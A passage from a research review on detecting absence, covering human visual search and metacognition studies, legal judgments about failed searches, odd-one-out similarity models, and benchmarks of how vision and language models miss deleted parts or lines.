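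| Presence shape / absence shape | Extra confidence for presence (scale of 0 to 1) | Time saved for presence | Area under the curve, presence / absence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q / O | 0.11 | 37 ms | 0.72 / 0.68 |
| C / O | 0.05 | 6 ms (not reliable) | 0.70 / 0.75 |
| Tilted line / vertical line | 0.12 | 68 ms | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Curved line / straight line | 0.12 | 51 ms | 0.76 / 0.75 |
| Upward-tilted cube / downward-tilted cube | 0.00 | 9 ms (not reliable) | 0.75 / 0.72 |
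| Reversed N / normal N | −0.04 | −30 ms | 0.71 / 0.71 |

The prediction about confidence held for all four pairs that differ in a visual feature, and the prediction about speed held for three of them. The fourth pair's 6 ms difference in speed is described as significant in the article's discussion, but the test in the results gives p = 0.504. Neither prediction held for the cubes or the letter N. People were slower and less confident when they reported a reversed N, although a reversed N is easier to find in a search than a normal one.

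The results did not support the prediction that confidence would be a better guide to accuracy for presence than for absence. The small advantage for Q was no larger than a general preference for one answer would produce, and for C and O the difference was reliably in the opposite direction. In the pilot data reported in their plan, Mazor and colleagues found an effect of 0.81 standard deviations for Q and O after allowing for that preference, but in the full experiment it was only 0.08.

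A seventh experiment showed that the method could detect the effect. People had to tell a faint striped pattern from visual noise, so a whole object was either present or absent. All four predictions held. People reported the pattern 124 ms faster than its absence, and with confidence 0.20 higher. The areas were 0.75 for presence and 0.68 for absence. Mazor and colleagues conclude that poorer insight into one's own accuracy is limited to the absence of concrete things at a particular place, and does not come from a general habit of treating absence as the default.

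The experiments used brief, masked shapes, and the researchers warn that other ways of making shapes hard to see might give different results. They also excluded many people, including 198 of the 304 recruited for the experiment with tilted lines, partly because their measure works only for people who make some errors. The results for confidence and speed suggest that someone who correctly reports a missing part tends to be less sure of it, but they don't show that the person is worse at knowing when to trust the judgment.

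### Knowing that one would have noticed

In *Inference about Absence as a Window into the Mental Self-Model*, Mazor argues that absence is harder to be sure of because people can infer that an object is absent only if they believe they would have noticed it had it been there.

This can be put in numbers. Suppose a reader finishes a chatbot reply about ibuprofen without noticing a warning for people on blood thinners. Let p be the share of such replies that contain the warning and d the chance that the reader notices a warning that is there. If the reader never imagines a warning, then

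P(absent | not noticed) = (1 − p) / [(1 − p) + p(1 − d)]

Suppose half of all replies contain a warning. If a reader who notices 95% of warnings sees none in a reply, there is a 95% chance that the reply has none. For a reader who notices only 60%, the chance is 71%. Both readers have the same experience, so one who notices 60% of warnings but believes they notice 95% will be 95% sure that the warning is absent and right 71% of the time.

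Several experiments suggest that people use beliefs about their own abilities in this way. Strack, Förster and Werth (2005) led one group to believe that common words are easier to remember than rare ones, and another group to believe the opposite. In a later memory test, the first group was more likely to call common words new, and the second group was more likely to call rare words new. Participants apparently reasoned that they would have remembered such a word if it had been on the list.

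These beliefs can be wrong. People spot a reversed N among normal Ns at once, so they could also tell at a glance when there isn't one. But they are slow to report that it is absent, and their search times are as would be expected if they had checked every letter. Mazor takes this to mean that people don't know how easily they would have spotted the target.

Even rats seem to take into account whether they could have detected something. In *Rats distinguish between absence of events and lack of evidence*, rats learned that a light signaled sugar water, and then the sugar water stopped coming. For some rats, a metal plate blocked the drinking spout during this phase, so they could not find out that it was empty. These rats went on expecting sugar water much more than the rats that could check.

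Some philosophers disagree that people have to infer absence. Anna Farennikova argues that someone who returns to a café table and finds their laptop gone sees its absence directly, as a mismatch with what they expected to see. Mazor replies that a waiter standing in front of the table would also create a mismatch, but the owner would not conclude that the laptop was gone, so the owner must also know whether the laptop would have been visible. On both accounts, a precise expectation makes an absence easier to notice. For example, a missing J is much easier to spot when a row of letters is in alphabetical order than when it is in random order.

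### Searches that found nothing

A police file poses the same problem, because it may record that investigators looked for something and did not find it. A person reading such a file is the closest human counterpart to an automated auditor. In *Biased evaluation of incriminating and exonerating (non)evidence*, Eerland and Rassin (2012) gave 188 law students a file of about 22 pages on a man suspected of assault. Four of the five groups also read about further investigations, which had either succeeded or failed. These were meant either to incriminate the suspect, for instance by finding his fingerprints on the victim's clothes, or to clear him, for instance by finding that a witness had an ulterior motive. The table gives the results from Eerland's thesis.

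| Further investigations | Average estimate of guilt | Share who would convict |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 58% |
| Found incriminating evidence | 84% | 83% |
| Looked for incriminating evidence and found none | 67% | 42% |
| Found exonerating evidence | 63% | 32% |
| Looked for exonerating evidence and found none | 71% | 46% |

Successful police searches changed the average estimate of guilt by about 15 and 5 points, and failed searches changed it by about 1 and 3. But the overall difference between successful and failed searches was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07), and most of it came from the incriminating evidence. Eerland and Rassin found no feature-positive effect in the decisions to convict, although the differences were in the direction of one.

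It may also be reasonable to give a failed search less weight. Suppose the police find fingerprints in 40% of cases where the suspect is guilty and 2% where he is innocent. Finding them multiplies the odds of guilt by 20. Failing to find them multiplies the odds by 60/98, or about 0.6, which is a much smaller change. Participants in a pilot study had judged the two kinds of evidence equally informative, but that was only their opinion, and the experiment had no correct answer to compare the students' judgments with.

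Wells and Lindsay (1980) used data from an earlier police line-up experiment in which 84% of witnesses picked the suspect when he was the culprit, and 60% picked him when he was innocent. With 100 witnesses in each condition, 84 of the 144 identifications (58%) would be correct, and 40 of the 56 failures to identify the suspect (71%) would involve an innocent suspect. The failures are therefore the better evidence, yet investigators tend to treat them as uninformative. Rassin (2013) found that people could think of more alternative explanations for a failure to identify anyone than for an identification, which may be why they discount the failure.

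In a follow-up to the case-file experiment, Eerland and four colleagues gave psychology students the same file and 32 sentences about further investigations. The sentences came in matched versions, such as "Fingerprints of the suspect were present on the victim" and the same sentence with "absent". The students recalled 39% of the exonerating findings that were present and 20% of those that were absent. For incriminating findings, recall was about 29% in both cases. But when the students listed what they had used to judge the suspect, they named 13% of the absent incriminating findings and 21% of the present ones, and 8% of the absent exonerating findings and 20% of the present ones. They were also more likely to leave out a finding they had remembered if it was an absent one.

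The strongest evidence that people give absence too little weight comes from a card problem with a correct answer. In *Missing the dog that failed to bark in the nighttime*, Cherubini, Rusconi and colleagues (2013) described two decks of 100 cards to 126 Italian students, telling them how many cards in each deck carried each of several letters. The students then saw one card and had to decide which deck it probably came from. In every problem, the letters on the card pointed to one deck and the missing letters pointed to the other.

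In a simplified example, two decks have 100 cards each. The letter B is on 60 cards in deck 1 and 40 in deck 2, and C is on 90 cards in deck 1 and 50 in deck 2. Suppose a card from one of the decks has a B but no C. The B favors deck 1 by 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1, and the missing C favors deck 2 by 50 to 10, or 5 to 1. Together they favor deck 2 by about 3.3 to 1, but someone who considers only the letter on the card will choose deck 1.

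The students relied too heavily on the letters that were present. This was largely true however rare the absences were, and also when the table directly gave the number of cards without each letter. Students who relied more on the letters that were present also tended to be more confident in their answers.

Other studies found that people can use absences well. Cherubini and colleagues cite a 1981 study by Christensen-Szalansky and Bushyhead in which physicians in a real clinic showed no significant tendency to undervalue absent symptoms. Those researchers were cautious about the result because an absent symptom may often coincide with a present one that the physicians were using instead. *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (2017) reports two experiments in which people judged whether gaps in data were coincidences or part of a pattern. Their judgments fitted a simple Bayesian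 model.

A search that finds nothing can also strongly affect a verdict. Gwen Jenkins and Regina Schuller (2007) had people read about a woman who said a man had drugged and assaulted her. According to Eerland, readers thought the man less likely to be guilty if a laboratory had found no drugs in her blood or urine. This effect disappeared when an expert added that a negative test does not rule out drugging. Readers were thus willing to treat the negative result as evidence, but they took into account whether the test would have detected the drug.

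Most of these results come from students, and the two experiments with the assault file come from one research group in the Netherlands. The file mentioned the missing fingerprints, and the card problem listed the letters that were not on the card, so neither task tested whether people would think of the missing item themselves.

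## Free choices of the odd one out among three concepts

Most of the experiments so far had one right answer, but there is none when someone picks the odd one out of a suit, a flamingo and a car. They might choose the flamingo because it is the only living thing, or the car because it is the only machine. Psychologists use such free choices to study which properties people rely on when they compare objects, and researchers now use the same task to test how closely models resemble people. The usual formulas for these choices imply that an object stands out more when it lacks a feature than when it has an extra one, the reverse of the pattern in visual search.

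### The THINGS data

The largest collection of such choices uses THINGS, a database of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) reports 4.7 million judgments from 12,340 people, who saw photographs of three objects at a time and picked the one least like the other two.

The 1,854 objects can form about 1.06 billion triplets, so even this collection covers less than half a percent of them. To predict the rest, Hebart and colleagues scored each object on a set of features and had a computer adjust the scores until they fitted people's choices. The best fit had 66 features, many easy to name, such as "animal-related" or "colorful".

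These scores predict about 64% of choices, compared with 33% for guessing. Hebart and colleagues estimate that no set of scores could predict much more than 68%, because people disagree about many triplets. Individuals were more consistent with themselves, making the same choice 86% of the time when they saw a triplet again after 16 to 20 others.

### The choice rule in both directions

Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues (2022), in *VICE*, give the usual rule for turning feature scores into choices. Every score is zero or more. The similarity S of two objects is the dot product of their scores, which means multiplying the two objects' scores on each feature and adding up the results. The more similar two objects are, the more likely people are to pair them and leave out the third. For objects i, j and k,

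P(people leave out k) = exp(S_ij) / [exp(S_ij) + exp(S_ik) + exp(S_jk)]

Suppose three objects differ in a single feature, which each object either has (a score of 1) or lacks (a score of 0). Two objects that have the feature get a similarity of 1 × 1 = 1. Every other pair gets 0, even when both objects lack the feature.

| Triplet | Similarity of the three pairs | Chance that people pick the odd object |
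|---|---|---|
| Two have the feature, one lacks it | 1, 0, 0 | e/(e + 2), about 0.58 |
| One has the feature, two lack it | 0, 0, 0 | 1/3 |

The rule therefore predicts that people pick a feature-absent target 58% of the time, but a feature-present target only a third of the time, which is the chance rate. Features that all three objects share equally don't change this, because they add the same amount to every pair. Raising the distinguishing feature's score from 1 to 2 increases the predicted rate for feature-absent targets to 96% and leaves the rate for feature-present targets at one in three.

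Real objects seldom differ in only one feature. In a triplet of two chairs and a lion, the lion is the only animal, but people will still pick it as the odd one out because the chairs have so much else in common. The prediction applies only when the two objects that lack the feature don't share an extra feature in its place.

The rule's asymmetry also depends on scoring absence as zero. If having the feature counted as 1 and lacking it as −1, two objects that both lacked it would be as similar as two that both had it, and the rule would pick the odd object 79% of the time in both directions. Muttenthaler and colleagues rule out negative scores to make the features interpretable, and do not present this choice as a finding about how people treat absence.

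### Tversky's contrast model

An older theory gives the same direction. In *Features of Similarity* (1977), the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed that two things seem more alike the more features they share, and less alike the more features only one of them has:

similarity(a, b) = θ × (features of both) − α × (features of a only) − β × (features of b only)

The weights θ, α and β determine how much each part matters. The model gives similarities instead of choices, but these can go into the same exponential rule. Suppose again that one feature separates the objects, with θ = 1 and α = β = 0.5.

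| Triplet | Similarity of the matching pair | Similarity of each mixed pair | Chance that people pick the odd object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two have the feature, one lacks it | 1 | −0.5 | 0.69 |
| One has the feature, two lack it | 0 | −0.5 | 0.45 |

In this model, an object with an extra feature stands out because the feature makes it less similar to the other two. An object that lacks a feature the other two share stands out more, because sharing the feature also makes those two more similar to each other. This difference exists whenever θ, the weight of shared features, is above zero, and disappears when θ is zero.

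### Why the direction reverses

These numbers are calculated from the formulas, not measured from people's choices. They go in the opposite direction from the presence advantage in visual search but don't contradict it, because the two tasks require different things of participants.

In both visual search and free choice, the absence of a feature contributes nothing. This helps a person searching for a circle with a line among plain circles, because the plain circles produce no signal that could hide the line. In a free choice, people look for the two objects that belong together. If two objects have stripes, people can pair them and leave the third out, but a spoon and a cloud don't form a pair just because neither has stripes.

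Search experiments also differ in that they measure speed and accuracy. The 58% is only a preference, so people who choose another object have not made a mistake.

None of the studies cited here tests whether people or models favor one direction in free choices. The fitted THINGS scores can't settle the question, because they come from a method based on the assumption that shared absence adds nothing. A fair test would need feature labels from another source, such as lists of properties that people write down for each object, though these lists also have omissions. Muttenthaler and colleagues point out that someone may write that an animal is found in Florida but forget to write that it is an animal.

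### How closely models agree with people

Researchers usually infer an image model's choice from the numbers it computes for each photograph, rather than asking it to choose. They find the two photographs with the most similar numbers and count the third as the odd one out. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) did this with an earlier set of 1.46 million THINGS judgments, and *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) did it for 162 models with almost 4.6 million. Agreement with human judgments can be modest. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision*, raised it from 43.7% to 49.9% by training a model to match recordings of human brain activity.

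Many of these tests use cosine similarity, which compares the relative sizes of each object's scores and ignores their overall size. Two objects with identical scores therefore get the maximum similarity, whatever features they lack. If the three objects in the one-feature example also share some other feature, the odd object stands out equally in both directions. Whether the same scores produce an asymmetry can therefore depend on how the researcher compares them.

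Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, asked 30 models that answer in text to name the object least similar to the other two in each of 500 THINGS triplets. GPT-5.5 agreed with people most often, on 56.2% of triplets, and Claude Opus 4.8 agreed on 47.6%. A program that always named the object in the same position would have scored 39%, and none of the seven small open models beat that score. Newer and larger models were not reliably closer to people. For example, GPT-5-Nano scored 54.6%, while the later GPT-5.4 scored 39.2%.

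Athreya and Malladi compare these scores with a ceiling of 86.3%, the rate at which people repeat their own choices. Different people agree much less often, so the 68% that Hebart and colleagues estimate is probably a fairer ceiling for a model that has to predict a stranger's choice. The best models come fairly close to it.

Other researchers collect a model's answers and fit feature scores to them, as Hebart and colleagues did for people. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gathered 4.7 million judgments from models. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) identifies these models as ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. The judgments again yielded 66 features, many of which resembled the human ones. But the fitting method doesn't allow negative scores for models or people, so the resemblance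 can't show that the two treat the absence of a feature in the same way.

In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) compared 77 open models to find out what makes a model's judgments human-like. They chose 128 THINGS objects, such as a lion and a banjo, and asked each model about 35,000 triplets of their names. They used the answers to build a map of each model's concepts, with similar objects close together, then rotated, shifted and resized it to fit the human map as closely as possible. Each model's score was the share of variation in the human map that its map explained.

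The best predictor of a high score was instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. Models with wider internal layers also did better. Training on images as well as text predicted a slightly worse fit after Studdiford and colleagues controlled for other differences. General ability was an imperfect predictor, since several open models with much lower benchmark scores than GPT-5.4 fitted the human map better. The comparison between models and people isn't quite even, because the models read words while people saw photographs. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) also notes this difference in the THINGS data.

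Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2025), in *Cat, Rat, Meow*, avoided this problem by using 2,539 triplets of words that at least 17 people each had also judged as words. They tested 32 language models by comparing their internal representations, and also asked the instruction-tuned models for an answer. The table shows how often three of the models agreed with the majority of people. Guessing would get 0.50, and the average person agreed with the majority 82% of the time.

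| Instruction-tuned model | Agreement of internal numbers | Agreement of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The smallest model's internal numbers matched people's judgments almost as well as the largest model's did, but its answers were no better than guesses. The internal figures are slightly inflated because they come from each model's best layer. Some disagreements between models and people were consistent. For example, most people said that "cat" is closer in meaning to "meow" than to "rat", while the internal numbers of every model without instruction tuning placed "cat" closer to "rat".

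These two studies named one item, the anchor, and asked models which of the other two was more similar to it, rather than asking for the odd one out. Studdiford and colleagues treat the two questions as equivalent and found that they lead to comparable maps. But the questions are not equivalent for a test of direction, because the model can never choose the anchor as the odd one out. If the anchor is the only object that lacks a feature, the answer can't show whether the missing feature made it stand out.

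Even perfect agreement with people would not show that a model detects absence. A model can pair two dogs and leave out a chair because of what the dogs share, without detecting anything that the chair lacks. An overall agreement score could also hide a large difference between the two directions, since it averages over all kinds of triplets. Because no choice is wrong, researchers can't compute a detection rate or a false-alarm rate from these data.

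### How context changes the odd one out

Context can change which features determine the odd one out. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) describes a triplet of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. A model without context left out the dog, the only one that isn't a vehicle. With a picture of a deer as context, people left out the canoe, the only one without an animal. In both cases the odd one out lacks a feature that the other two share, which is consistent with the choice rule.

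Born and colleagues built a model that uses the context picture to change how much each feature counts. They compared it with a version trained on the same data that ignored the context. Across six underlying image models, using the context raised agreement with people by about 7 to 10 percentage points, for example from 59.8% to 68.7%. Born and colleagues inferred people's judgments of these triplets from a different task. People had picked the two of eight pictures most similar to a central one, and the researchers assumed that those two were also more similar to each other than to a picture the person had passed over.

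In *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026) asked people which of three images differed most in a given aspect, such as lighting, pose or background, and collected about a million votes. Two randomly chosen votes on the same question agreed 67.5% of the time. The best existing model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with a random voter 58.4% of the time, and a model that Wang and colleagues trained on the votes came within 2.8 percentage points of the human figure.

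Naming the aspect spares the judge from having to work out what to compare. But AI models wrote the list of aspects for each triplet, and people could get an aspect removed by voting "can't tell" but could not add one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their data may systematically leave out aspects that the models did not list.

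## Visual search experiments with artificial vision models

Unlike a free choice among three concepts, a visual search has a right answer, so researchers can swap the target and the distractors and check whether a model does better in one direction. Several groups have tested artificial vision models on the classic displays, but few compared the two directions fairly, and most of the differences they found don't involve a missing feature.

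### A network with a simulated gaze

In *Visual Search Asymmetry*, Gupta, Wu and colleagues (2021) built eccNET, a neural network that moves a simulated gaze around a display. They based it on an existing network trained only to name objects in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Like the human eye, eccNET processes the display in fine detail at the point of gaze and more coarsely farther away. It receives one picture of the target and one of the display, compares their visual features, and moves its gaze to the place that best matches the target. If the target isn't there, it moves to the next best match. The researchers converted the number of looks into reaction times, allowing about 252 ms per look plus a fixed 376 ms for pressing a key.

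They tested eccNET on six earlier experiments with people, most of them led by team member Jeremy Wolfe. In five, the condition that was easier for people was also easier for the network. For example, eccNET found a curved line among straight lines much faster than a straight line among curved ones, although nobody had trained it to search. In the sixth, people had found a line tilted by 20 degrees among vertical lines slightly more easily than a vertical line among tilted ones, but eccNET found the vertical line more easily.

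Gupta and colleagues tried three simpler programs, and none reproduced the human pattern. One looked at random places, one compared raw pixels, and one always looked at the most conspicuous spot. Giving eccNET equally fine detail across the whole image weakened its asymmetries.

To test whether experience determines the direction of the asymmetry, the researchers retrained eccNET and repeated one of the six experiments, which used shaded discs. People find a disc with the opposite shading more easily when the shading runs vertically than when it runs sideways, probably because they are used to light from above. eccNET showed the same asymmetry after training on ordinary photographs, but none after training on handwritten digits. After training on photographs rotated by 90 degrees, it found the odd disc more easily when the shading ran sideways. It still named objects correctly 66.7% of the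 time, compared with 72% for the original, so the rotated photographs had not simply ruined its vision.

This is good evidence that training images can determine which search is easy, but weaker evidence about missing features. The experiment compares vertical shading with sideways shading and does not swap the target and companions within one pair, and neither disc lacks a part. In another of the six experiments, both people and eccNET found a shape without a crossing among crosses more easily than the reverse, so the easier target was the one that lacked a feature. Experience plausibly causes some asymmetries, which fits the earlier finding that readers who know both N and И can find either one efficiently. But Gupta and colleagues did not retrain the network for a search in which one item has an extra part.

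### The same question in both directions

Burden, Prunty and colleagues (2025), in *I Spy With My Model's Eye*, gave a similar shading task to multimodal language models, which take images as well as text. Each image showed up to 18 discs shaded to look like spheres, one of them lit from the opposite side to the rest. The model had to say which quarter of the image contained that sphere, so a guess would be right 25% of the time. Thirty people did the same task and saw each image for 1.5 seconds.

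The experiment is one of the fairest comparisons of two directions so far, because the instructions were identical for every lighting direction and the model had to choose a place instead of answering yes or no. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with the models' figures averaged over the four quarters of the image.

| Light on the odd sphere | People | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.2 90B |
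|---|---|---|---|---|
| From below | 91 | 73 | 43 | 50 |
| From above | 81 | 55 | 33 | 51 |
| From the right | 67 | 43 | 30 | 38 |
| From the left | 63 | 38 | 30 | 44 |

Like people, GPT-4o and Claude did better when the odd sphere was lit from below, while Llama did equally well both ways. Claude placed the odd sphere in the bottom-left quarter in more than 60% of its answers. This bias lowered its scores, but it can't explain the difference between the top two rows, because the targets were spread about evenly over the four quarters.

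A sphere lit from below is an unfamiliar item among familiar ones, like a reversed N among normal Ns, and it has no missing part. The result therefore extends the evidence for an effect of familiarity to language models, but does not show whether they find an extra part more easily than a missing one.

Burden and colleagues ran two other tests that came close to showing whether models have this kind of asymmetry. In one, models had to find a larger circle among smaller ones. GPT-4o did this correctly 83% of the time when the size difference was large, but the target was never the smaller circle. In the other, the target was either a 2 among 5s or a 5 among 2s. People did about equally well both ways, but the published results for models combine the two.

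Weng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *OddGridBench*, showed 19 models grids of identical icons with one odd icon. In the size test, the odd icon was 5% to 15% smaller or larger than the rest. The accuracy figures for size combine both cases, so they don't show whether smaller or larger icons were easier to find. GPT-5 found the odd icon in 9.5% of these grids, and people found it in 69.3%. Most models did better on other kinds of difference, such as color and rotation, but the best model averaged 68% overall, compared with 87% for people. *Vision-Language Models Can't See the Obvious* also describes "striking discrepancies" between models and people on displays in which one item should pop out.

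Weng and colleagues trained a small model on 30,000 grids, starting with the easiest, and its overall score rose from 17% to 83%. A model's poor result on an unfamiliar display may therefore reflect its training more than any lasting limit on what it can detect.

### Tilted and vertical bars

Wick tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on the classic search for a tilted bar among vertical ones, or a vertical bar among tilted ones. The displays had 4, 8, 16 or 32 bars, and half contained the target. There were 25 displays for each combination of search direction, number of bars and target presence, for a total of 400. Each display came with one question, either "Is there a tilted bar?" or "Is there a vertical bar?"

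Because a model's answer has no reaction time comparable to a person's, Wick counted reasoning tokens, the small pieces of text a model produces while working toward an answer. These are the results for displays without a target.

| Question | Bars in the display | GPT-5.5 correct | GPT-5.5 median tokens | Claude Opus 4.8 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a tilted bar? | All vertical | 100 of 100 | 241 | 51 of 100 |
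| Is there a vertical bar? | All tilted | 100 of 100 | 69 | 96 of 100 |

Both models had the most trouble confirming that there was no tilted bar. GPT-5.5 stayed accurate but used more than three times as many tokens, plus 7 more for each added bar. Claude produced almost no reasoning and was right about half the time.

Claude's 49 errors in the first row were false alarms, in which it reported a tilted bar when every bar was vertical. They were not misses of a feature-absent target, which would mean overlooking the one vertical bar among tilted ones.

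The human asymmetry, in which a tilted bar is easier to find, comes mainly from displays that contain the target. GPT-5.5 made no errors on those displays in either direction. Wick does not report GPT-5.5's token counts or Claude's accuracy on them.

Claude's false alarms could come from poor sensitivity or from bias, and its accuracy on the displays with a tilted bar would help distinguish the two. If it said "yes" to 49% of those displays as well, it could not tell them apart from the displays without one. If it said "yes" to nearly all of them, it could tell the two kinds apart fairly well but was too ready to report a tilted bar.

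The wording of the question also changed with the target, and Wick points out that the word "tilted" could itself have affected the answers. Asking which bar is different, as Burden and colleagues did with the spheres, would avoid this problem. Wick also had no human results for these displays and compared the models with results from older experiments.

The network eccNET went against the human pattern on tilted and vertical lines too, but this does not confirm Wick's result. Gupta and colleagues used only displays that contained the target, and the clearest differences Wick reports come from displays without it.

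### Reasoning tokens as a measure of effort

In another experiment, Wick asked models to find a red T among red Ls and black Ts, and compared their results with about 76,000 human trials from an earlier study. A further search for a black T among black Ls removed color as a cue. The table shows the search slopes, in milliseconds per item for people and tokens per item for models.

| Searcher and target | Slope with the target | Slope without it |
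|---|---|---|
| People, red T | 9.2 ms | 25.7 ms |
| GPT-5.5, red T | 4.98 tokens | 2.94 tokens |
| Claude Opus 4.8, red T | 0.90 tokens | 0.07 tokens |
| GPT-5.5, black T | 3.8 tokens | 12.5 tokens |

In the search for a red T, each added letter slowed people more when the target was absent, as is usual in hard searches, whereas both models used more extra tokens per added letter when the target was present. Wick suggests that the models may use tokens to confirm and locate a target they have found, and stop early when they are going to answer "no".

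This pattern is not general, however. When GPT-5.5 searched for a black T, its slope was more than three times as steep without the target as with it, and human slopes are also steeper without the target. These slopes also don't show how a model handles missing features, because they compare displays with and without a target.

GPT-5.5 used more tokens on crowded displays, but not mainly because the small letters were hard to make out. When Wick blurred the images, its token count rose only if the blur was severe. Across 16 combinations of task, display size and target presence, GPT-5.5's token counts correlated with people's reaction times at 0.73.

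The correlation was only 0.21 for Claude Opus 4.8, which Wick had run in a mode where the model determines how much to reason. In the search for a black T, it answered correctly every time and used three or four tokens regardless of the number of letters. A model can do a lot of computation without writing any of it down, so a constant token count doesn't mean that the search was effortless.

Studies of other tasks differ on how well token counts match human effort. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) tested people and models on finding the best explanation for a set of facts, and found a link between token counts and human response times even after controlling for item length. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found no general link for 50 made-up words. A link would not prove that people and models work in the same way, a caution that *Humans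 and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) makes about its own comparison on content moderation. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) calls token count a coarse measure of computation.

Token counts are most useful when reported alongside accuracy to compare two conditions in the same model. They can show that GPT-5.5 reasoned for longer about one question than another, but they are weak evidence that it searched the display item by item.

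### Misses and false alarms

In *Human-Like Attention?*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026) asked 1,250 people and three small Google models whether an image contained a solid yellow square or, in three-dimensional scenes, a solid yellow cube. The question stayed the same, and only the other items in the image changed. The images had 4 to 256 items, and half contained the target.

In one condition, all the other items were yellow squares or cubes with a textured surface, so the target was a true feature-absent target, the only item without texture. With 256 items, the models missed it about half the time but almost never reported it when it wasn't there. When the target differed in color, they made errors on fewer than 5% of images of any size.

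This resembles the difficulty humans have finding a plain circle among circles with lines. But Zhang and colleagues did not run the reverse search, for one textured square among plain ones, so it is unclear whether the models find texture hard to detect in both directions or only in this one.

The errors went the opposite way when the distractors were yellow circles and blue squares. The models missed the target in at most 9% of images, but in the largest displays they reported it in more than half of the images that didn't contain it. In three-dimensional scenes with three kinds of distractor, one of them textured, the models again missed the target and raised almost no false alarms. People were consistently more accurate when the target was absent, and usually took longer over those images.

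The models and people otherwise had trouble with much the same displays, and their error rates had a correlation of 0.82. An overall error rate would therefore have hidden the difference in the kind of error they made. One display is also not enough to show whether a model tends to miss things or to report things that aren't there, since the same models did both when only the surrounding items changed. Claude's false alarms with vertical bars could likewise be specific to that display.

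### Missing parts in photographs

The newest of these experiments tests models on one object at a time, without others to compare it with. For *MissingBench-Verified*, Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) edited one essential part, such as a bicycle's handlebar or a kettle's spout, out of photographs of ordinary objects, making 452 pairs of original and edited photographs. Nine models released in 2026 received one photograph at a time and answered whether the named part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible. The question was the same for both versions.

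The table shows how often five of the models, and three human annotators, answered "not visible".

| Judge | Part removed (detection rate) | Part present (false-alarm rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 70.1% | 2.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 54.2% | 1.5% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.0% | 5.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 46.9% | 0.2% |
| MiMo v2.6 Pro | 39.6% | 3.8% |
| People | 97.6% | 0.0% |

The models did much worse than people, even allowing for a slightly inflated human score. The annotators' answers determined which photographs were edited further, so the final set favored pictures that they could judge correctly. All nine models failed on 73 of the edited photographs.

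Luo and colleagues also asked five models to list every part they could see. The models listed the removed part for between 20% and 49% of the edited photographs, so naming the part in the question doesn't explain the errors. Telling the models in writing that a detector had not found the part reduced the errors, especially when the report came after the model's first answer. Even then, between 44% and 85% of the initial errors remained, depending on the model.

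Part of the problem is a strict threshold for reporting an absence. Luo and colleagues tried two prompts on a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B. With the standard prompt, it answered "not visible" for 29.4% of the edited photographs and 2.9% of the originals. With a prompt that called it a careful visual inspector and asked it to work step by step, those rates rose to 45.6% and 7.5%. These rates give a sensitivity (d′) of 1.35 for the first prompt and 1.33 for the second. The new prompt made the model more likely to report a missing part, but no better at distinguishing edited photographs from originals.

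With a d′ of 1.35 and equal numbers of edited and original photographs, even the best threshold would give only about 75% correct answers, which is below human accuracy.

The model may also fail to use information it has. Luo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on Qwen3-VL-8B's internal activations to separate edited photographs from originals. It reached an AUC of 0.89 to 0.94 in all but the earliest layers, while the model's own answers without reasoning reached 0.82. But the classifier may have picked up traces of the editing, since a classifier trained only on an image region far from the removed part did as well as one trained only on the region where the part had been.

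These photographs test whether a model detects a missing part, but not whether it detects an extra one. Luo and colleagues cite Vo and colleagues (2026), who found that models also miscount when something is added, for example by reporting the usual number of legs for an animal with an extra one. Models may therefore describe the usual form of an object whether a part is missing or extra. An experiment that removed an expected part from some photographs and added an unexpected part to others could show whether missing parts are harder for models to detect than extra ones.

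## Deletion experiments with lists and documents

Two groups of researchers have run that kind of comparison with text, planting both additions and deletions and counting how many of each a model found. In AbsenceBench, the model sees the complete original next to a shortened copy. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave models a list of accepted answers but no original, so they had to work out for themselves what belonged on the list.

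### Deleted lines in poems, numbers and code

Fu and colleagues built AbsenceBench from three kinds of document. The poems have 100 to 1,000 lines. The number sequences rise, fall or come in random order. The code changes come from GitHub, and each adds or removes 10 to 200 lines. The researchers deleted about 10% of the lines or numbers, gave 14 models the original and the shortened version, and asked for a list of exactly what was missing. For the poems, the prompt described a student practicing a recitation who might have skipped some lines.

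They scored the answers with F1, which combines recall, the share of deleted lines that the model lists, with precision, the share of listed lines that really were deleted:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model that copied out the whole poem would have perfect recall, but only one in ten of its lines would be right, so its F1 would be about 18%. These are the F1 scores of six of the models, in percent.

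| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code changes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 | 42.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32.8 | 58.7 | 29.0 | 40.2 |
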